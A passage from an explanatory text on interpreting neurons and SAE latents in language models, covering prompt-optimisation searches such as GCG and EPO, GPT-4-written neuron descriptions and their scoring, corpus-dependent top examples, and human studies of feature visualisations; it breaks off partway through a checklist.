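Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, considers all positions at once. Applied to a neuron, it works like this:

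1. Start with a prompt of random tokens.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get a score for every token at every position.
3. List the k tokens with the highest scores at each position.
4. Create a batch of candidates, each of which replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's list.
5. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the one with the highest activation.
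6. Repeat from step 2.

The method is greedy because it keeps only the best candidate in each round, and each candidate differs from the current prompt by a single token. Like plain gradient ascent on images, it tends to produce gibberish, often a mix of languages, punctuation and word fragments.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended GCG into a method for feature visualisation, which they call Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). They tested it on Pythia-12B, a model with nearly 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. EPO maximises:

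objective = activation − λ × cross-entropy of the prompt

The cross-entropy measures how improbable a prompt is under a language model. To compute it, we take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it, then average over the tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the values are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and the cross-entropy is 2.53. In the Pile, 12-token sequences have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, as reasonably similar to real text.

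The fluency weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up for more natural text. The best value varies from neuron to neuron and can't be known in advance, so EPO uses several at once. In the published settings, it maintains eight prompts of 12 tokens each, one for each of eight weights spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each round has three steps:

1. For each of the eight prompts, compute the one-hot gradient of the objective, including the fluency term, and list the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
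2. Create 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one random token with one from the lists, which gives 256 candidates.
3. Run the model on all 256, and for each of the eight weights, keep the candidate with the highest objective.

One candidate can fill several of the eight places. The results were substantially worse when the researchers required eight different candidates. A run tests 76,800 candidates over 300 rounds and takes about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card. It produces a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which the run found no alternative that was more fluent and also activated the neuron more strongly. GCG is the special case with one prompt and a fluency weight of zero.

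The search often gets stuck at prompts that no single swap can improve. Every 30 rounds, EPO therefore picks a random fluency weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that is best at that weight, and discards the other seven. This makes the set of prompts much worse at first, but within about ten rounds it is typically better than before across the whole range of fluency.

Thompson and colleagues found that EPO depends heavily on its settings, which they had not tuned systematically. Shorter lists of tokens made the search converge faster, but the resulting prompts were much less fluent. The range of weights suits activations and cross-entropies of similar size, so a target with activations in the hundreds would need larger weights.

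### Two prompts for the "example" neuron

Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce examples. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times with different random starting prompts. One of the fluent results was "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The highest activation came from "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,", which reached 10.16 at a cross-entropy of 8.16. Four of EPO's eight weights show how the choice between them changes:

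| Fluency weight λ | Objective for the fluent prompt | Objective for the gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.37 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.72 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 1.39 | 2.5 | −1.2 |

The gibberish prompt has an activation 2.82 higher than the fluent prompt and a cross-entropy 4.68 higher, so the two score equally when λ = 2.82 / 4.68, or about 0.6. Every restart uses a λ of at least 0.667, so it would keep the fluent prompt if these were the only two available.

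The 60 runs showed that the neuron responds to more than one phrase, including "i.e.", "eg", "so if", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple" that someone would otherwise have to search a very large corpus to find. Almost every prompt with an activation above 5 contained a phrase of this kind. Below 5, many unrelated texts activated the neuron, so it is polysemantic, and EPO's best prompts show only some of what it responds to.

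Some prompts combined several such phrases. Thompson and colleagues think this suggests that the neuron detects each phrase separately and responds more strongly when several are present. The evidence is mixed. A prompt ending in "example f.ie." reached 7.43, barely above the 7.34 for the fluent prompt with "so for example". The two highest activations came from prompts that had a string of gibberish followed by an ordinary ending ("example," and "so for example"). Something in the gibberish may have raised the activation, so a cleaner test would change only the final phrase.

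The researchers also ran EPO once on each of six neurons they hadn't selected for being interesting. They checked which tokens mattered in some of the resulting prompts by trying 32 replacements at each position and recording how far the activation fell. A layer 2 neuron depended mostly on tokens near the end of its prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones. This check is useful for any optimised prompt because it separates the tokens that excite the neuron from those that only make the text fluent.

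Neuron 1000 in layer 3 was harder to understand. Its prompts contained words for components ("modules", "subsystem"), list numbers, and the word "depending", even at the highest activations. EPO found stronger activations than the dataset search did, but they didn't lead to a clear description.

### Search compared with dataset examples

For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 passages that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of ordinary text, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the passages did, so the advantage did not come only from gibberish. The search took 60 runs, or more than three hours of computing for one neuron.

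EPO's advantage was less robust for random directions. The researchers picked 50 random directions in Pythia-12B's residual stream at each of seven layers and looked for prompts that moved the stream as far as possible along each one. They compared 1,024 random prompts, a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile, and EPO. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO moved the stream furthest. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile search did slightly better.

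One possible reason is that a random direction usually doesn't correspond to any single feature, so there may be no short phrase that moves the stream far along it. If so, the result is weak evidence about neurons that do have a clear preferred phrase. But it is also the broadest comparison in the study, with 350 targets rather than a handful of neurons, and the corpus was only a fifth as large as the one for the "example" neuron. Anyone who reports that an optimised prompt beats the dataset should therefore say how fluent the prompt is and how much text the dataset contains.

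### Latent 234 in GPT-2 small

Thompson and colleagues suggested trying EPO on SAE latents, which should be less polysemantic than neurons. Later in 2024, other researchers did this with Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small. They arbitrarily chose latent 234 at layer 10, whose dataset examples are about legalising or decriminalising something. On the first attempt, EPO produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any dataset example.

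That is encouraging, but the Neuronpedia examples for this SAE were easy to beat because they come from only about 3 million tokens of text. The search for the "example" neuron covered about 160 times as much text, and a larger search for latent 234 might well have found a passage that activates it more strongly.

The researchers also tried to activate two latents at the same token, which would be very rare in a corpus. They paired latent 234 with latent 17165, which responds to Wonder Woman. A handwritten sentence about Wonder Woman campaigning for legal cannabis activated both, but at different tokens. EPO found a prompt that activated both strongly at one token, but only when the fluency weight was very low, and neither latent reached its maximum.

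These experiments show that the method can work on GPT-2 small. They cover too few latents to estimate a success rate, and they don't include any of the model's MLP neurons. The larger tests use newer models.

### ContextBench

*ContextBench* includes a task in which a method has to produce fluent text that activates a given latent. The task covers 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers selected by hand to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. The detailed results are for the 102 Gemma latents and count only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because higher values indicate gibberish and very low ones often mean that the text repeats a word.

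In this range, EPO beat the best dataset example for about 95 per cent of latents, and GCG did so for 69 per cent. GPT-4o did so for only 17 per cent, although it had the dataset examples and a written description of each latent. EPO also beat GCG for 92 per cent of latents, mainly because most of GCG's prompts fell outside the permitted range.

The size of EPO's advantage is less certain. Activations are multiples of the highest dataset activation, and EPO's prompts average 3.1. But the same results list one dataset example at 35 times the dataset maximum, which should be impossible, so the scaling must be wrong for at least one latent. The win rates are more reliable because they compare prompts for the same latent, and a scaling error would affect both prompts equally.

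The search can add to a description of what a latent responds to. One latent's dataset examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading description on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o followed it and failed, while EPO's prompts showed that the latent responds mostly to the digit 1.

*ContextBench* also tests two ways of helping EPO when it gets stuck, both of which change several tokens at once. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives the current prompts to GPT-4o and adds the variations GPT-4o writes to the population. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with some random others, and replaces the rest with text from LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO for 60 per cent of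 latents and did worse for 37 per cent; the figures for EPO-Assist were 57 and 38 per cent.

### ADAPT and the noisy gradient

GCG does much better when gibberish is allowed. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared methods by activation alone on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, and GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent of them. This is consistent with *ContextBench*, which disqualified most of GCG's prompts. The setup also favoured GCG, as the researchers partly acknowledge. GCG improved six prompts independently and only the best one counted, whereas EPO's six prompts competed with one another and tended to become similar. EPO also ran for only 50 rounds, whereas Thompson and colleagues used 300.

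A third method, BEAST, builds a prompt from left to right, as a language model generates text, and does not use gradients. Cardoso and colleagues had it keep 128 unfinished prompts, extend each with tokens that had a high probability under the model, and keep the best 128 extended prompts. BEAST and EPO were almost exactly tied. BEAST did slightly better than GCG in the last layers and worse in the early ones, and these two methods often failed on different latents.

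ADAPT, the researchers' own method, therefore combines the two approaches:

1. It builds starting prompts in a similar way to BEAST, in three separate groups, but can also insert tokens in the middle.
2. In each round, it randomly chooses between GCG's gradient-guided swaps and swaps that use tokens the model considers likely at that position.
3. It reserves places for the best prompts of each group, so one early success can't crowd out the others.

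A fluency penalty starts weak and increases later in the run. ADAPT beat GCG for 70.4 per cent of latents, EPO for 78.6 per cent and BEAST for 84.0 per cent. A run took about 80 seconds on one A40 graphics card. These figures are for one model, and nobody has published a comparable test on GPT-2.

Cardoso and colleagues also measured how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens. For 50 latents, they took prompts from GCG's earlier runs and tested 64 new swaps at a time, drawn from the 1,024 tokens it ranked highest. Tokens near the top of those 1,024 were hardly more likely to raise the activation than tokens near the bottom. But the top tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because a few of them raised the activation a great deal.

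The gradient's scores were somewhat more reliable for tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, where higher-scoring tokens raised the activation more often. The gradient is therefore reasonably good at ruling out most of the vocabulary but poor at choosing among the rest. It also gave low scores to some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, so GCG would never have tried them. This supports ADAPT's use of the model's own predictions as a second source of candidates.

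The starting prompt also affects the result. The researchers chose 50 latents from the last three layers, giving more weight to those on which GCG had performed poorly. They ran GCG three times from a prompt written by a language model and three times from a string of random tokens. The written prompt led to a higher activation in 62 per cent of cases. Even from the same starting prompt, the best and worst of the three runs typically differed by 20 per cent of the highest dataset activation, purely because of random choices in the search.

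### The dispute over fluency

Thompson and colleagues introduced the fluency penalty because they expected readable prompts to be more useful to a person studying a neuron. They also found that prompts were easier to understand when a larger model judged the fluency. *ContextBench* also favours fluent prompts, arguing that they are more likely to occur in real use and reveal more about how the model works. Its human fluency ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy.

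That correlation shows that cross-entropy is a good measure of fluency, but not that fluent prompts make it easier to work out what a latent responds to. Cardoso and colleagues found no sign that fluency helps with this. When they added fluency penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 to GCG, higher penalties led to lower activations, which counts against the idea that a penalty helps the search by keeping it from getting stuck.

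They also had three people, one of them an author, rate prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, the raters saw a description, its dataset examples, and one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT. They scored each prompt from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's ratings, while ADAPT's were significantly higher. For GCG without a penalty, ratings correlated with activation at 0.645. Prompts that activated a latent more than any dataset example were mostly easy to interpret, even when they were gibberish.

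This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it has weaknesses. The raters already knew what each latent responded to, so they only had to recognise a pattern, not discover it. A reader who has only the prompt might benefit more from fluent text. The correlation may also be somewhat too high, since the researchers chose ten of the latents because their prompts had very high activations.

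The third weakness is that a penalty weight of 1 may have been too small to affect the results. Most of the 60 latents came from the last layers, where activations tend to be much larger. If a latent's highest activation is 100, raising the cross-entropy from 4 to 8 at a weight of 1 subtracts only 4 per cent of that activation. For the "example" neuron, with activations of about 10, the same weight would rule out the gibberish prompt. A better test would scale the penalty to each latent.

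People rated ADAPT's prompts as easier to interpret, but this could have several explanations. ADAPT has its own fluency penalty, which rises to 3, and it takes many of its tokens from the model's own predictions, which tends to make text more natural. It also reaches higher activations.

Both sides can be partly right, because a fluency penalty does the same job as the constraints on optimised images and brings the same risk as a learned prior. It fills the prompt with plausible words that the neuron may not respond to. A reader can't tell from the prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" that "frequency" is probably irrelevant. Readers don't look for a theme in gibberish, so it doesn't mislead them in this way, but they may miss the one phrase that matters.

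Fluency penalties can also produce odd text. When the researchers who worked on GPT-2 small ran EPO on the first version of Gemma 2B, many of the resulting prompts began with fragments such as " increa" and " secon". Gemma gave these fragments unusually high probabilities at the start of a text, so the penalty favoured them. The researchers avoided this by putting the standard opening of a chat message before every prompt.

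For now, it seems best to look at several prompts from different points on the frontier and check which tokens matter by replacing them. A phrase that appears in both fluent and gibberish prompts is probably what the neuron responds to.

### Recognising a failed search

Repetition is the easiest sign of failure to spot. When Thompson and colleagues used EPO to maximise the logit of a particular next token, the search often just repeated that token, so they banned it and its variants from the prompt. Repetition is harder to judge when the target is a latent. If a latent responds to one word, a prompt that repeats the word may correctly identify it but show nothing about the context. Cardoso and colleagues point out that methods like BEAST, which only add tokens at the end, are especially prone to repetition. These methods measure the activation at the last token, so every new token has to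 activate the latent itself, and the search can't improve the words before it.

Results that vary between runs are another warning sign. Across the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who ran EPO only once might have concluded that the neuron has nothing to do with examples.

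Two runs can end on different phrases because one run failed or because the neuron is polysemantic and responds to several unrelated things. Comparing the activations helps to tell which. If both phrases produce similarly high activations, the neuron probably responds to both. If one reaches 10 and the other 2.4, the second run has most likely got stuck at a local maximum.

The search often gets stuck because some words consist of several tokens. Suppose a neuron responds to " marmot", which the tokeniser splits into " mar" and "mot". Replacing one token gives " mar" followed by something unrelated, which is less fluent and may not activate the neuron at all. Only changing both tokens at once would help, and neither GCG nor basic EPO can do that.

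The clearest sign that a search has failed is that its prompt activates the neuron less than the best dataset example does, since that example proves that a better text exists. The comparison is only fair if the prompt is long enough, because 12 tokens may be too few to strongly activate a neuron that tracks the subject of a whole page. Beating the dataset is weaker evidence that the search succeeded, especially if the dataset is small.

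### When a search is worth its cost

Search time grows with the number of targets, while one pass through a corpus collects examples for every neuron and latent. At 80 seconds each, a single run for all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small would take 34 days on one graphics card. GPT-2 small is much smaller than Gemma 2 2B, so the actual time should be shorter, but doing several runs per neuron would lengthen it. Neuroscope and Neuronpedia already provide dataset examples for these neurons, so running a search for every neuron makes little sense.

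A search is more useful for a few targets that no public viewer covers, such as a new direction or a combination of two latents. It can also test an idea that the dataset leaves open. For example, if a latent's top passages are all in French and about cooking, a search restricted to English tokens could show whether the topic alone is enough to activate it.

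## Describing what a neuron responds to and checking the description

To turn a neuron's top passages or an optimised prompt into a claim about the neuron, someone has to describe the pattern in words. We can then test the description on new text. If the description is "responds to fruit", the neuron should have a high activation on a text about apples and a low one on a text about buses.

### How GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL

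GPT-2 XL has far too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so Bills and colleagues automated both the description and the check. For each neuron, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large set of texts and keep those that activate the neuron most. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the numbers as 50,000 texts, of which the top 20 supply the examples.
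2. Show GPT-4 top texts as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and have it write a short description.
3. Give the description to GPT-4 again, without the activations, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token of some test texts. The prediction is an average of the eleven numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives to each.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

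A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the real activations scores about 0. The usual test set contains five texts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Most neurons are rarely active, so random texts alone would often contain no activations to predict.

Suppose a neuron responds to lemons and GPT-4 describes it as responding to fruit. To keep the example small, the test set has one top text and one random text, each with five tokens:

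| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| " a" | 0 | 0 |
| " ripe" | 2 | 0 |
| " lemon" | 8 | 8 |
| " and" | 0 | 0 |
| " salt" | 0 | 2 |
| " the", " bus", " was", " late", " again" | 0 each | 0 each |

Both columns have an average of 1 over the ten tokens. We subtract that average from every number, multiply each resulting real value by the matching predicted value, and add up the products to get 54. The squares of the resulting real values add up to 58, and so do the squares of the predicted ones. The score is 54 divided by the square root of 58 × 58, or 0.93. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

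### Low scores and their possible causes

More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were also lower in later layers. They dropped sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

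A score may be low because the neuron has no short description, because GPT-4 failed to find a good one, or because GPT-4 wrote a good one but failed to predict activations from it. There is evidence for all three. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and predicted activations from a description more accurately. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them.

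To find out how much the low scores were due to the neurons themselves, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that are easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activations, and then used the gradient to adjust the direction so that its real activations matched the predictions better. Atkinson and Feucht report that after several rounds in layer 10, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. GPT-4 can therefore score well when a direction is easy to describe. But because the search selects directions for this quality, it doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses them.

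The correlation also ignores how much the errors matter to GPT-2's output. Bills and colleagues checked this with an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with the predicted activations ÷ change with the neuron's average activation)

The change is the average, over the tokens, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If using the neuron's average activation changes the probabilities by 0.04 and using the predicted activations changes them by 0.01, the score is 0.75. A description scores 0 if it is no more useful than the average.

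This takes too much computation to do for every neuron, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the simple correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, since GPT-4 might have been writing descriptions that only GPT-4 could use.

The ablation score still measures only whether the description predicts the activations that matter to the output, not how the neuron changes that output. OpenAI also acknowledged that the descriptions capture a correlation and not a mechanism, so even a description with a high score could fail on unusual text.

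### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the description. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

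On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their descriptions. Of the phrases that activated a neuron, only 50 per cent fitted its description. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a better result on this test.

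The lemon neuron shows how a description can score well and still be wrong. "Fruit" scored 0.93 because the test texts contained no other fruit. If we replace " bus" with " apple", the score falls to 0.61, because GPT-4 would predict an activation of 8 for " apple" and the real activation is 0. But if one text in 200 mentions another fruit, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance that five random texts will include such a text. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that responds to "2000" and is described as "year 2000 and 2001".

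EleutherAI, a research organisation that builds open tools for describing latents, explains that simulation scoring favours descriptions that are too broad. Its example is a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" fits every text that activates the unit, and random texts rarely contain "stop" in another context, so the scoring is unlikely to reveal that the description is too broad.

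The test by Huang and colleagues is strict in one respect. They counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, while the descriptions came from the texts with the highest activations. Many of the phrases that activated a neuron without fitting its description may therefore have activated it only slightly. The low threshold can't explain why the neuron was inactive on more than a third of the phrases that did fit.

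They also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that GPT-2 XL uses. They gave the model simple tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. The researchers then copied the activations of selected neurons from one prompt into another. If the neurons whose descriptions mention numbers carry the number of miles, the model should convert the number from the first prompt instead of the one in the second.

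Neurons selected by GPT-4's descriptions did no better than random ones, except those for numbers. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words in the test prompts had a much larger effect, and in the first layer the top 20 per cent of these accounted for 80 per cent of the whole layer's effect. So the MLP layers carry this information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons carry it.

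Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer. In GPT-2 Large, restoring the " an" neuron alone recovered half of the difference between two logits, but that is an easier test to pass, because a logit can change a lot without changing the model's answer. A neuron can fail the intervention test and still have an accurate description if other neurons carry the same information.

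Part of the problem is that ordinary language is vague. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear what would count as an error. For example, "pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta.

### Describers trained for the job

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 without further training. Choi and colleagues, who studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained separate models to write descriptions and to predict activations from them. First, GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They scored the candidates with the predicting model and trained the describing model on the best one for each neuron. The describing model then wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in Llama, and they kept the best one for each.

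Generating many candidates helps because their quality varies widely. One neuron in the last layer responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". Out of five candidates, the one that described this scored 0.86. The next best, which mentioned capital letters such as "A" and "B", scored 0.28, and another scored 0.01.

The whole procedure cost about 5 cents per neuron. On a sample of neurons, its descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those written by people. The cost is an improvement, but the comparison of scores favours the automatic method, which had used the same kind of score to choose among 25 attempts. The test set also contained 20 top texts and only 5 random ones, so descriptions that were too broad were even less likely to score badly than in OpenAI's test. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-2 XL's because the model, the predictor and the mix of texts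 differed.

### A stricter language for descriptions

Boggust and colleagues tackled the vagueness of ordinary language by replacing it with "semantic regexes", named after the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. A description consists of components with fixed meanings:

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | One exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
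| Field | Anything in a category | "red", "blue" |
| Context | Another component, but only in a certain kind of text | "Green" in "Green Party", not in "green apple" |

Components can follow one another, be alternatives or be optional. For example, a latent that responds to a politician's surname after a title is written as a field for political titles followed by a field for surnames. The researchers developed the language by studying thousands of features on Neuronpedia, adding components until they could describe every feature they looked at.

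They tested it on 100 SAE latents from each layer of GPT-2 small and on latents from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the descriptions. One test works in the opposite direction from simulation. GPT-4o-mini writes new texts that fit the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the latent more than random texts do. A description that is too broad does badly because many of the new texts don't activate the latent.

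Semantic regexes were about as accurate overall as ordinary descriptions, and on this test they beat the method based on Bills and colleagues for every set of latents. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 for the older method and 139 for a newer one. In user studies, they helped people form accurate ideas of what a latent responds to. The language makes clear whether a description means an exact word, its variants or a whole topic, but its components are less strict than they look, since someone still has to decide whether "turquoise jewellery" belongs to the field of colours.

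### Scoring well without reading the description

Even a well-designed score can mislead if the test examples give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees a description and a short text with some tokens marked, and must decide whether the marked tokens fit the description. The score is the average of two shares, the share of activating texts the model gets right and the share of non-activating texts it gets right, so guessing gives 0.5.

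Neuronpedia stores the results of such tests for GPT-2 small's SAE latents at layer 8. It cuts most of the activating texts to 17 tokens around the highest activation, so the ninth token is usually the one that activates the latent most. In a random sample of 500 latents, this was true of 91.3 per cent of the activating texts. In the non-activating texts, the marks are on other tokens. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the description. It scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions.

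Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the program actually put the marks in the non-activating texts at other random positions, the rule would score about 0.88 and its advantage would no longer be clear. A simpler rule that only counts the marks avoids most of this uncertainty. It scored 0.969, because non-activating texts have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in activating texts.

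OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL have a similar problem, because they list each neuron's five top texts before the random ones. Chen predicted an activation of 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. On 400 neurons, this rule scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. In the lemon example, the same rule would predict 1 for the five tokens from " a" to " salt" and score 0.42, even though it contains no description of what the neuron responds to.

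GPT-4 had no information about the order of the texts, so it can't have used this shortcut. But the comparison shows that knowing which texts activate the neuron at all is enough to score 0.2, without any knowledge of individual tokens.

The descriptions do contain some information. Chen had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations of the same 400 neurons, and it scored 0.197 with the right descriptions but 0.017 when they were shuffled among the neurons. For 49 SAE latents, Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's short texts to 0.331 on passages cut at random points, although the passages were also longer and included more random text. The latents' ranking stayed broadly the same. This suggests that scores are more useful for comparing descriptions on the same test than for measuring how good a description is. Chen recommends always reporting the score alongside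 the best rule that ignores the description.

### Top texts that change with the corpus

All these methods start from top texts, which can themselves be misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem when they repeated an experiment on a different corpus. They had taken single coordinates of the vector that represents a whole sentence in BERT's last layer and collected the ten sentences with the highest values on each. Like Baeumel and colleagues, they call these coordinates neurons.

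For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from a collection of novels described people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had used only one of these corpora would have had a clear and confident description of the neuron, but it would have differed from one corpus to another.

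The researchers then tested how common this is, using about 625,000 sentences from four corpora. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. They recorded whether the sentences had anything in common:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
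| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. Random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The corpora are very different, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. Some found a pattern in just over half of the sets, while another found more than one per set.

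A small example shows how the first two causes work together. Suppose a vector has two coordinates and the neuron is the first coordinate. On Quora, questions about songs are near (3, 5) and questions about maths are near (1, 6). On Wikipedia, sentences with dates are near (3, −5) and census figures are near (1, −4). The neuron's top sentences are about songs on Quora and dates on Wikipedia, although it represents neither.

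Comparisons between corpora need care. When the researchers compared the top ten activations from two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than any top sentence from the other. For those neurons, the pattern in the corpus with lower activations may describe only moderate activations, so it might be weaker evidence against the description based on the other corpus.

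The illusion may also be weaker for GPT-2's MLP neurons, which have an activation function of their own. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token are less likely to be affected, since they should promote it in any context. The paper took its top texts from the Pile, and each set came from at least two of the Pile's collections. It acknowledges that a neuron could still be misread if its highest activations all came from a single kind of text. This is a concern for Neuroscope and Neuronpedia, the public tools for viewing GPT-2's neurons, because both take their passages from a single collection of web pages.

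### How much image visualisations help people

Researchers have tested image visualisations more directly, by measuring whether they help people predict what a neuron will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and images that activate it least. Some people saw images optimised by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and others saw real photographs. Both groups then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates the channel.

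With optimised images, people were right 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With photographs, they were right 92 per cent of the time, answered almost four seconds faster and were more confident. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 65 per cent of the time with optimised images and 73 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and photographs remained more useful even for channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret.

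This is good evidence that optimised images are informative and that photographs are better for recognising similar photographs. It doesn't test the main argument for optimisation, which is that it separates what makes a channel respond from what merely appears alongside it. Someone who thinks a dog channel responds to grass can still choose the right photograph if the dog in it is on grass.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test that argument. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the channel responds to dogs, for example, covering the grass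 should reduce the activation less than covering the dog.

The 323 people recruited online were right about 67 per cent of the time with optimised images. With photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, they scored 66 to 67 per cent. People who saw no example images scored 60 per cent, perhaps because covering the main object in a picture is usually a good guess. So optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even on the task that should have favoured them. The two lead researchers also took the test, and their results showed the same pattern.

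Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They showed that optimised images can mislead by building networks in which these images have nothing to do with how the network processes photographs. This is possible because optimised images look so different from photographs that a network can process the two separately. A channel could respond to dogs in every photograph and still produce an optimised image of something else. Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce that exact arrangement. More worryingly, they also found that ordinary networks process optimised images quite differently from photographs.

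The same objection applies to text, because a gibberish prompt may strongly activate a GPT-2 neuron in a way that no ordinary sentence does. This is another reason to check a description on real text. Nobody has tested GPT-2's optimised prompts on people as thoroughly as Zimmermann and colleagues tested images. Replacing a word would be an easy equivalent of covering a patch of an image.

### A checklist for a description

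Suppose the top passages for a neuron in GPT-2 small are all about lemons. Before reporting that it responds to lemons, a researcher can make five checks:

1. **Use a second corpus.** Collect the top passages again from a different kind of text, such as novels or computer code. Compare the activations as well as the topics. If the novels reach only a tenth of the original activations, a different topic there matters less.
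2. **Look at lower activations.** Sample passages from the whole range and count how many mention lemons in each part of it. *Beyond Top Activations* identifies the habit of testing only the strongest examples as a source of unreliable results when people judge descriptions.
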